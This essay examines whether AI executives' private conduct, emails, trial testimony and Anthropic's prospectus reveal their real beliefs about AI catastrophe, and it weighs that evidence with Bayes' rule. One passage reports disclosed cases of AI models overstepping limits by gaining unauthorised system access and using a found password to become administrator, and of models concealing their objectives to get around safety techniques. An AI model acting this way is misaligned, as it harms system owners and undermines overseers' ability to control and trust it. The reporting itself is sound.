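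People with a terminal illness sometimes spend as if they have little time left. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many Americans with AIDS sold their life insurance to investors for cash they could use while they were alive. Effective drugs arrived in 1996, and some of those who recovered had already spent their savings and run up debts, though their choices would have looked sensible if the drugs had not come.

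These cases are poor models for a healthy person who fears extinction. A dying patient may sell a policy to pay for treatment, and may be too ill to enjoy a holiday. In a 2013 paper, Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo estimated that a substantial increase in chronic illness lowers the value of extra spending by about 11%, a mild form of state-dependent value. A healthy person who expects the world to end in ten years expects to have ten healthy years to spend their money and no heirs to leave it to.

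### What mortgage traders did with their own houses

After the financial crisis, many people suspected that bankers had sold mortgage investments knowing that the US housing market would crash. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by examining the bankers' own home purchases and sales. Its "revealed belief approach" is the best model for making the argument about AI leaders carefully.

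"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" sampled 400 people from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference on securitisation, the business of turning loans into investments that banks can sell. Most were vice presidents and managing directors whose job was to price such investments. The study used public records to trace every home they had owned between 2000 and 2010. It did the same for 400 share analysts who didn't follow housebuilders, and for 400 lawyers of similar age and location who didn't specialise in property.

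"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" first set out how foresight would show up in people's home purchases and sales. People who saw a crash coming might have sold homes in 2004 to 2006. If they thought a crash was likely but couldn't guess when, they would at least have avoided buying a second home or moving somewhere more expensive. Their trades would also have made more money, or lost less, than other people's.

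| In 2005, per 100 homeowners | Securitisation staff | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The securitisation staff did the opposite of what people who foresaw the crash would have done. Compared with the analysts, they bought most eagerly in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York. Measured against keeping the homes each group had owned in 2000, the staff's trades did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts' over the decade. Staff who sold mortgage investments did about 6 points worse than those who bought them, although people most suspected the sellers of knowing better.

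Cheng and colleagues considered the rival explanation that securitisation staff bought houses because large bonuses in the boom made them feel rich. The analysts worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose, but by less. The securitisation staff sold the homes they had bought in the boom unusually quickly once prices fell, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last. They did not borrow a larger share of the price, as they might have if they planned to leave the loss with a bank.

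The main gap is that the economists couldn't see these people's other investments. Some may have bet against housing elsewhere, although that was difficult to do directly. The result is also an average, so if 20 of the 400 had known what was coming, the purchases of the other 380 would have hidden their caution.

This study succeeds where most inferences about AI leaders fail, partly because it concerns a housing crash. Homeowners live through a crash and bear the loss, whereas people might not survive an AI catastrophe. The economists deliberately studied homes rather than company shares, because people may hold their employer's shares out of loyalty. Loyalty may also explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff are reluctant to sell their shares.

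Finance insiders' own housing choices suggest that most of them didn't know the crash was coming and believed their own optimistic sales pitch, although many people in 2009 were sure they must have known. This is a good reason to be careful with the claim that AI executives privately know how things will turn out, whether they are said to know that the danger is real or that it is hype.

### Chief executives who kept their options too long

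Studies of executives' shares are more disputed. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) examined the heads of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. These executives received options, which give the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. A chief executive can't sell the options, but once they vest he can use them to buy shares and then sell those shares. Since his salary and reputation already depend on the company, a cautious one should do this fairly early if the share price has risen a lot.

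The economists judged that an executive should have used at least some of his options if the share price was at least 67% above the fixed price in the fifth year, for example $50 for an option to buy at $30. Of the 113 executives who had this opportunity at least twice, 58 repeatedly held on to their options.

Inside knowledge of good news doesn't seem to explain why the executives held on. On average they gained nothing by waiting, and only about 46% of the time did they do better than if they had sold and bought a broad market fund. The same people also tended to hold on repeatedly, which looks more like a personal trait than a response to inside information. Malmendier and Tate concluded that these executives were overconfident about what they could do for their companies. They also found that when cash increased, these executives' companies raised investment by more than other companies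 did.

Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked this reading against personality assessments from four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had held with candidates for senior jobs. Of the candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those kept options until the final year. The nine had scored lower on listening, analytical skill and openness to criticism, which fits the psychological profile of overconfidence, but nine people is a very small sample. Bayat, in *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence*, followed chief executives as they moved between companies and reached the opposite conclusion. If keeping options reflected personality, an executive should do it at every company, but Bayat found that conditions in the company and the market had a considerable influence, and rejected the measure.

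Economists with data on hundreds of executives still disagree about what it means when an executive holds on to shares. The threshold for selling also depends on assumptions about how much risk executives can tolerate and how much of their wealth is in the company. By this standard, Amodei ought to sell a great deal once his lock-up ends. If he doesn't, even Malmendier and Tate wouldn't take that as evidence of whether he thinks AI will kill everyone.

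### What bond markets imply about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the inference to the whole economy. If enough people followed the saving rule and tried to save less or borrow more, the real interest rate would rise until lending matched borrowing. If every investor believed there was a 25% chance of extinction over ten years, the rate should rise by about 2.9 percentage points. Expecting AI to make everyone much richer should also raise the rate, probably by more. If people expected their spending to grow by 10% a year instead of 2%, and γ in the saving rule was 2, the rate should rise by 16 percentage points.

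In early 2023, long-term real rates were far below that level, and the three economists concluded that markets expected neither outcome soon. They supported the growth half of the argument with data from many countries, which showed higher long-term real rates where forecasters expected faster growth. But no rich country has ever forecast decades of 10% growth, let alone extinction, so the argument relies on extrapolating far beyond the data.

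The most direct later test points the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. They interpret this to mean that investors came to see either very fast growth or extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, as less likely. But bond yields respond to a lot of other news, so a few weeks around a small number of releases is a noisy sample. The inference would also be unreliable if the 2026 economic model is right that the safe interest rate falls to near zero as AI speeds up growth, because falling yields might then mean that investors had started to expect transformative AI.

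Rising rates would be just as hard to interpret. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose by about a percentage point between early 2023 and mid-2025, which could be the first sign that investors expect transformative AI or the result of heavy government borrowing. Even if beliefs about AI were clearly the cause, the rise wouldn't show whether investors expected AI to go well or badly. Rates also reflect the views of all investors, weighted by wealth, so the views of a few AI executives would barely affect them.

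### What a good test needs

The experiment on Camping's followers worked largely because he gave a date. Before 21 May, a believer and a doubter had every reason to choose differently. Without a date, almost any behavior is compatible with expecting the end a bit later. Hubinger's timeframe of a decade gives some basis for judging his choices, but Amodei's 25% has no date, so nobody can say what he ought to be doing about it this year.

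The choice also has to be a costly signal in Spence's sense, meaning that it costs people who hold the belief less than people who don't. Taking the $5 cost a convinced follower nothing and a doubter up to $495. Among the AI cases, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms comes closest to meeting this test, while bunkers and unsold shares fall far short.

News stories about AI leaders almost always lack a suitable comparison group. Reporters compare technology billionaires' ranches with their readers' lives, when the useful comparison is with people who made similar fortunes in supermarkets or insurance. They also tend to start with a bunker and infer the belief behind it, so they don't write about the AI executive who owns one house and has a normal pension. Cheng and colleagues chose their subjects from a conference list before they knew what anyone had bought, so uneventful records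 counted as much as striking ones.

Researchers could copy that design fairly easily, because hundreds of people signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 and American property records are public. They could compare the signatories with computer scientists and executives of similar age and income who didn't sign, and count how many in each group bought remote land in the following years. This would give some evidence about fear of a survivable collapse, but none about fear of extinction.

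The Camping experiment is the better model for testing beliefs about extinction, but the lower probabilities would make those beliefs much harder to detect. Suppose researchers asked AI company staff how much money they would need in four years to give up $100 today, and paid them for real. Someone who sees no risk and discounts money at 5% a year would ask for about $122. Someone equally patient who puts extinction at 25% over ten years would ask for about $136. If differences in patience gave the amounts a standard deviation of $60, the researchers would need about 260 AI staff and 260 similar engineers elsewhere for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the staff put extinction at 10%, they would need about 2,000 people in each group.

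Anthropic has enough employees to fill even the larger study, which would show what they believe on average. But for one chief executive, a $14 difference would be too small to distinguish from the effects of his patience, his mood and how little $100 matters to him.

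## Whether private records contradict public statements

Emails that a chief executive never expected the public to read might show what he believes, which an experiment can't isolate. If AI leaders are hiding fear of catastrophe, they should sound more worried in private than in their speeches, and if they are hiding disbelief, they should sound more dismissive. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many private records from the company's early years. Anthropic's prospectus allows a different check, because false statements in it carry legal liability.

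Private writing isn't always frank, since people write emails to get something from the reader. Altman's 2015 emails to Musk were partly a request for support.

### What Altman wrote in 2015

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine could wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal that needed the resources they were using. He also wrote that people might not be able to survive its arrival.

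On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded that it almost definitely wasn't. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-style pay if it worked. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court file.

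Altman's private email to Musk is consistent with his public blog post. Someone who privately thought AI was harmless would be unlikely to spend time wondering how to stop it. But Altman had a reason to sound worried, since Musk was already worried and could pay for the project. The blog post is better evidence of what Altman believed, because he published it three months before he proposed the project, when he had no AI company to advertise. In the email, Altman also argued that someone else would build AI anyway, which is the reason Amodei and others now give for building a technology they fear. He made that argument before he had an AI company to justify.

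A second email, also published by Internal Tech Emails, does show Altman planning how to present his views to the public. On 24 June he proposed a governing group of five, including himself and Musk, and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". They had apparently been discussing an open letter calling for regulation. Altman suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing it, with a message that the new project had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk replied, "Agree on all". This plan would have misled the public about how the letter came about, but the letter would still have said what Altman thought about the danger.

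The same email shows that Altman expected money to distort judgement. He wanted the researchers to have shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. OpenAI later did the opposite, and Brockman's fortune is in the company's own shares.

In public that June, Altman was blunter than in either email. He told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reports that he also said he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety if he were president. The remark about the end of the world was surely half a joke, but the 2015 records give no sign that he was hiding fear or disbelief.

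His public statements later became much calmer. In a November 2023 interview he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and that he thought the world was heading for its best time ever. He may have changed his mind as he watched how AI systems behaved, or he may have softened his words once he had investors and regulators to reassure. The 2015 emails don't show which, but they make it unlikely that he was pretending to be worried at the start.

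### Money, control and fear at the trial

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) describes it as a contest over whether either Musk or Altman could put safety ahead of money and control. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits.

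The clearest gap between private and public words concerns money. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes two entries from Brockman's personal notes. In September 2017 he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions. In court he said that the mission had always been his first goal, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He may have wanted both the mission and the money, but readers of OpenAI's public statements in 2017 would not have guessed that he was thinking about making a billion dollars.

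In an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They said they had neglected the question of who would control AGI because their shares seemed good enough, and compared this with experts who dismiss AI safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They also said they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because it seemed so hubristic. This was a private admission that their professed belief had stopped guiding their conduct for a while, not that the belief was fake. The people at risk of Huntington's disease who planned as though they were healthy behaved similarly.

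Control mattered even more in the 2017 negotiations. According to the same email, the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", though he had said he didn't want it. The email also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and why the CEO title was so important to him when his stated reasons kept changing.

Altman told the jury that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. As Altman recalled, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman called the moment "hair-raising", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was an interested witness recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier. OpenAI had told the same story in January, but it is on Altman's side of the case, so its account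 adds little support.

If Musk did say it, he was imagining a future in which AGI exists, his children are alive and somebody is still in charge. That is compatible with putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%, as is his worry about birth rates. The remark is harder to reconcile with his public position that no one person should control AGI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman told the court he held the same position and that it was part of the reason for founding OpenAI.

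The exhibits contain less about fear, partly because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She also told Musk's lawyers that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described (Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

The available records suggest that OpenAI's founders also talked about catastrophe in private. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints notes of a private call in September 2017, in which Sutskever suggested that the company's mission should be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI" ("ex risk" is short for existential risk). Musk agreed that a new entity with such a mission sounded better. He also said on the call that it was vital to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", so he also cared how the plan looked.

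Brockman's journal also contains an early attempt to infer an AI leader's beliefs from how he used his money. In November 2017, after talking to Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, Brockman noted that Musk wasn't going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. He wondered why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and "be the craziest thing and change everything". A good explanation is that Musk thought OpenAI had no chance without billions of dollars and doubted that anyone would provide them. A person who expects his money to make no difference has no reason to spend it, however important he thinks AGI is. Musk had also already given OpenAI roughly $38 million in all.

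Musk testified under oath that AI "could kill us all", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*. An oath deters lies about events, but it does little to deter insincere forecasts, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness didn't believe the forecast. The warning also suited his case, in which he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. A private text from February 2023 is slightly better evidence. After Altman complained that Musk's public attacks hurt, Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He was justifying himself to a rival, and he launched xAI later that year, but the text matches what he said in public.

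Each side had a strong motive to embarrass the other and had searched its files for years. A message in which Altman laughed at the idea of dangerous AI would have helped Musk show that Altman had deceived him, but none seems to have come out. If a leader who secretly thought the danger was nonsense had a 30% chance of writing so somewhere and having the other side find and use it, the absence of such a message would lower the probability that he was a disbeliever from 50% to about 41%. The real shift is probably even smaller, because the judge's restriction gave lawyers less reason to look for messages about danger.

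Several witnesses also attacked Altman's honesty. Sutskever confirmed that in a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The accusation concerned how Altman dealt with his executives, but it is still a reason to put less weight on anything Altman says about AI, whether warning or reassurance.

### What insiders said in September 2026

Coxon makes the most direct claim that AI leaders are hiding fear. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately", but named nobody and gave no figures. People may also sound more frightened when they talk to a frightened colleague, and at a company that recruits people for their concern about safety, they may express fear partly to fit in.

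Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports public posts by two colleagues who backed the researcher but were keeping their own jobs. Hubinger replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

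If Marks is right, the people with the most shares are the most worried, the opposite of what we would expect if wealth made people less worried. But most senior staff joined early, when Anthropic was a small group that had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they may have been more worried to begin with.

Coxon's evidence supports the idea that some executives hide their fear, but his account of OpenAI was different. He wrote that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which suggests that many of them are about as relaxed as they seem.

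### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

Seven weeks later Anthropic had to describe the danger in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. It acknowledged concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, and attributed them to regulators and outside researchers as well as people "within our organization". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

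Companies have a legal reason to be accurate in a prospectus. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over an important false statement or omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors, the officers who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they checked it carefully. The State of AI, a news site, argues that for five years Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that the filing changed this.

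But the law encourages disclosure. Omitting a known danger can be very expensive, while listing one that never materialises costs almost nothing and may protect the company in court, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. After Hubinger's post, they could hardly have left out extinction, because any shareholder who later sued would have quoted him. If a company whose leaders privately dismissed the risk would have included the warning 90% of the time, and one whose leaders feared it 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and the warning should barely change anyone's mind about what Amodei believes.

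The filing is also carefully worded. It doesn't say that the directors share the concern, and its phrase about people inside the company would be true even if it described only Hubinger and Marks. It gives no probability, so Amodei has gone much further in interviews than the filing does.

Some commentators have treated the length of the warnings as a sign of sincerity, but it is weak evidence. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing and 38 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's section had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600. But the section from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose directors are not thought to fear for humanity, had 50,400.

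The disclosures about past events are more useful. Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that one had used a password it found to become an administrator. Anthropic also reported, as Nolan notes, that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Companies have good reason to be exact about such events. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders pursue a suit against Google's parent company for describing a problem as merely possible when it had already occurred. Anthropic's disclosures show that Amodei has specific grounds for worry and that his company has put them in writing, but they don't reveal what he believes.

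Investors read all this and bought $81.3 billion of shares. The price closed 17% above the offer on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). Investors could have believed the warning and still bought, because extinction would make all shares worthless and so doesn't affect which ones to choose.

### Is the fear an advertisement?

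The opposing thesis is that AI leaders privately doubt the catastrophe they warn about. Its strongest form relies on a few incentives that all reward talk of doom, rather than on a conspiracy. A technology dangerous enough to end the world must be very powerful, which is what buyers and investors want to hear. One of the people Peck interviewed said of the attention to p(doom), "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." Peck also describes investors who think that companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI.

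Warnings may also bring rules that burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get such rules, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). The critic Gary Marcus regards OpenAI's and Anthropic's talk of a possible slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to soothe public anger. Altman's record can also be read as self-interested, since he sounded most alarmed when he was seeking Musk's support and became cheerful once he had a product to sell.

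Even if all these incentives are real, they don't show that leaders disbelieve their own warnings. If a leader would give the warning whether or not he believed it, the warning isn't evidence either way about his beliefs. A surgeon who earns money from operations has a reason to recommend one, so the patient should get a second opinion, but the fee isn't evidence that the operation is unnecessary. Showing disbelief would require evidence that the leader would have stayed quiet if he believed the warning, or a private record that contradicts what he said publicly.

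It also needs the warnings to pay, and whether they do depends on who is speaking.

| Speaker | What there was to gain | What there was to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, blog post, February 2015 | Attention, perhaps the goodwill of worried donors | Very little |
| Musk, in court, 2026 | The jury's sympathy | Looking like a hypocrite, since he owns xAI |
| Anthropic, before its listing | A name for power and responsibility, and perhaps helpful rules | Political attacks, harsher rules, a delayed listing |
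| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Respect from other safety researchers | Their employer's trust, and money if the listing suffered |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Fame and influence | His unvested shares and many future jobs |

Hubinger's post would have been a strange advertisement for Anthropic, which sells itself to businesses as the careful company, because in it the company's head of alignment science announced that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Sacks responded by demanding that Anthropic pause its share offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause all AI development (Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*), and such a pause would have hurt Anthropic at least as much as its smaller rivals. US law also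 restricts how a company may promote its shares before its prospectus is public, so a campaign run through employees' posts would have been a legal risk. The listing went ahead and did well, but nobody at Anthropic could have been sure of that in September.

Larger companies seem to have expected warnings of catastrophe to cost them money. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who have both made enormous sums from AI, have publicly dismissed the danger. If warnings helped sell AI, Nvidia would have as much reason as anyone to make them. A defender of the thesis that warnings are marketing can reply that they help a challenger stand out but do nothing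 for an incumbent. That is plausible for Anthropic, but it means the thesis explains only one company's tone and can't explain in general why people in AI say they are afraid.

The thesis is strongest for official statements, which a company can time and word to suit itself. When Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, they are at least partly advertising. The thesis is weakest for Altman's blog post and the three researchers' posts, where the writers had little to gain or a good deal to lose. Altman's later optimism came when reassurance was useful to OpenAI, just as his emails to Musk came when alarm was useful, so neither is good evidence of what he thinks now.

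## How much weight reports about private lives can bear

The test that shows Altman's optimism is weak evidence of his beliefs also applies to a bunker, a share sale or a resignation. An observer has to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely people who hold a belief are to act that way than people who don't. She can then use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change her mind.

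### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the theorem with American deaths in 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 raises the chance that they died that year from 0.9% to 8.2%. The evidence is strong, but death was so unlikely to begin with that it remains unlikely.

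Nobody has counts like these for AI leaders, so every number in the next two examples is an assumption. A person counts as worried here if they put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% or more. In the first example, an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a particular billionaire is worried, and 50% of worried billionaires and 40% of unworried ones own a shelter. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. When the observer learns that the billionaire owns a shelter, the odds that he is worried rise from 1 to 1.25, and the probability rises from 50% to about 56%.

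Now suppose that 2% of worried researchers and 0.1% of unworried ones give up shares to leave an AI company. Worried researchers are then 20 times as likely to do so, and learning that a researcher did it raises the probability that they are worried from the same starting point of 50% to about 95%.

However, that result depends heavily on the tiny percentage of unworried researchers who gave up shares. If it were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, perhaps because some were exhausted or had a better offer, the ratio would be 4 and the probability would be only 80%. In a workforce of 5,300, 0.1% is about five people and 0.5% is about 27.

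The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the researcher gave up the shares. Suppose she has only heard a rumour, and that similar false rumours circulate about one in every hundred people who kept theirs. The ratio falls from 20 to 2.7, because most of the rumours about unworried people are false. The same rate of false rumours would hardly change the ratio for shelters, because so many people own them anyway. Good sourcing therefore matters most for the rare acts that would be the strongest evidence.

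| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He owns a shelter | 1.25 | 12% | 56% | 92% |
| A rumour that she forfeited shares | 2.7 | 23% | 73% | 96% |
| Certain knowledge that she forfeited shares | 20 | 69% | 95% | 99% |

### What goes wrong between the conduct and the reader

Reporters choose striking cases. The BBC article on technology billionaires' preparations quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on how soon AGI might arrive, but does not describe how either of them lives.

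Selective reporting can remove nearly all of a story's value as evidence. Suppose 20 people run the leading AI companies, none of them is worried about catastrophe, and 10% of people that rich own a shelter. There is still an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 owns one, and a reporter who looks for that person will find them. If all 20 were worried and worry doubled the rate of ownership, the chance would be 99%. The headline "AI boss has bunker" would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, compared with 2 for learning that a randomly chosen boss owns a shelter.

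Details also disappear as stories are retold. In 2017 Reid Hoffman guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance". By 2025 the BBC was reporting that he had said about half of the super-wealthy, a much larger group, had it. In December 2026 the Russian site Vesti, retelling an article in the German newspaper *Bild*, wrote that "by some estimates" every second Silicon Valley billionaire had already bought such insurance (*Миллиардеры из Кремниевой долины строят бункеры на случай апокалипсиса*). Vesti left out Hoffman's name and the date, so his 2017 guess looked like a current statistic. Denials lose detail in the same way. Zuckerberg denied that he was building a doomsday bunker, but RTÉ wrote that he "claims it's just a bunker".

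Many accounts are second-hand or come from unnamed people. In an article about Zuckerberg's compound, Fortune (2024) cited the *New York Post* for a rumour that Bill Gates has underground areas beneath all his homes. Readers can't trace that rumour to anyone who has seen these areas.

A desire for privacy can look like fear of catastrophe. The BBC mentions a six-foot wall that hid Zuckerberg's Kauai site from a nearby road. A family that photographers follow would want such a wall whatever it believed about catastrophe.

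Readers can also count one story several times. Harrison Dupré based her October 2025 article partly on the BBC's, and the BBC had relied on *Wired* for Zuckerberg's shelter and on Karen Hao's book for Sutskever's bunker. A reader who treated five articles about the same shelter as independent discoveries, each with a ratio of 1.25, would multiply the odds by about 3 and conclude that the owner was 75% likely to be worried. The right answer is still 56%, because the articles all repeat one discovery.

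### When a bunker and no bunker both mean fear

Even a reporter who avoids all these faults can make a worse mistake, which is to read opposite conduct as a sign of the same belief. Such a reporter decides that a leader with a bunker is afraid, and that a leader without one is a fatalist who thinks no bunker would save him. She has made up her mind before looking at what either leader did. RTÉ had no details of any bunker belonging to Musk, but told readers that "you would presume" he had one.

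Under Bayes' rule, owning a shelter and not owning one can't both be evidence that a billionaire is worried. In the shelter example, the observer starts with a 50% probability that a given billionaire is worried, and 45% of all billionaires own a shelter. Learning that he owns one raises the probability to 55.6%. Learning that he doesn't must lower it to 45.5%, because the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, have to average 50%. An observer who expects to become more convinced whatever she finds should already be more convinced.

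Some leaders may fear AI but not build a shelter because they think it wouldn't help. Altman's remark that a bunker wouldn't help if AGI went wrong is an example of this reasoning. An observer can allow for this by separating fear of a survivable collapse from fear of extinction. Suppose that 80% of billionaires who fear collapse own shelters, that only 10% of those who fear extinction do, and that the two fears are equally common. Then 45% of worried billionaires own shelters. If 45% of unworried billionaires do too, owning a shelter is no evidence of worry about AI. But if an observer already knows that a billionaire is worried, learning that he owns a shelter raises the odds that he fears collapse rather than extinction from even to eight to one.

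When every hypothesis predicts an observation equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the observation doesn't change their relative odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, which such an observation can't do. Anthropic's founders holding shares they can't yet sell, for example, doesn't indicate what they believe about catastrophe, because the lock-up applies whether they are terrified, calm or cynical.

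### Which sources deserve more trust

Sources differ in how easily they can be wrong and in what the speaker would suffer for lying. This ranking goes from most to least reliable.

| Kind of source | Main cases | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony and ownership tables | Brockman's stake in OpenAI; the Anthropic founders' shares and sales; Amodei's donated shares | What someone owns, has sold or has given away |
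| Recorded or published first-person remarks | Altman's supplies and basements; Soares's lack of retirement saving; Coxon's and Kokotajlo's accounts of their shares; Altman's emails and Brockman's notes | What someone says he did or wanted |
| Named witnesses | Marks on the fears of senior Anthropic staff; Hoffman on billionaires' retreats; Altman on Musk's plans for control of AGI | What an identifiable person heard or guessed |
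| Anonymous accounts | Sutskever's bunker remark; the Kauai workers' guesses | That someone gave a reporter this account |
| Inference from property | Zuckerberg's shelter or Thiel's house in Buenos Aires as a sign of fear of AI | That the property exists |

Altman told his story about Musk under oath, but it is in the third row because a court can't check his memory of a conversation the way it can check a shareholding against a register. Kokotajlo's account belongs near the top of its row because OpenAI later wrote to former employees about the same exit terms.

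Anonymous accounts also vary in quality. Hao drew on several people who were present when Sutskever talked about a bunker, which makes outright invention unlikely. Sutskever's failure to deny the account adds little, because Hetzner and Ivanova asked for comment outside normal working hours.

Some parts of a story can be more reliable than others. Zuckerberg's ownership of the land on Kauai is well documented, and he has confirmed on camera that it has an underground shelter. Anonymous workers guessed that the shelter is for the apocalypse, and commentators inferred that he built it out of fear of AI. Readers often find the claim about AI as credible as the claim about the land.

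Well-documented conduct does not necessarily reveal what a person believes. The founders' shareholdings are the best documented of all the cases but have almost no bearing on p(doom). Sutskever's remark is much less reliably sourced, but it links a shelter directly to AGI. Coxon's and Kokotajlo's cases are both well sourced and revealing.

### Better tests

Commentators could write down what they expect before they know what a leader will do. For example, someone who suspects that Amodei privately expects an accident that ruins the company could publish a forecast before the Anthropic founders' lock-up partly ends in May 2027. She might give a founder with that fear a 60% chance of selling at least half of what he is allowed to sell by November, and a founder without it a 30% chance. A sale that large would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise a 50% suspicion to 67%. A smaller sale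 or none would have a ratio of 40 ÷ 70 and lower the suspicion to 36%. If she can't give two different percentages, she should not present the sale as evidence of what he believes.

The evidence for that test will be public. Directors and senior officers of companies listed in the United States must report trades in their company's shares within two business days, and since 2023 they have had to report gifts just as quickly. Outsiders will therefore be able to see how fast the Amodeis donate as well as how fast they sell. This matters because a founder who sells in order to give the money away isn't reducing his own risk. Many executives sell under plans fixed months in advance to avoid accusations of insider trading. For those sales, the informative date is when the executive adopted the plan. OpenAI is still private, so its leaders have no such duty.

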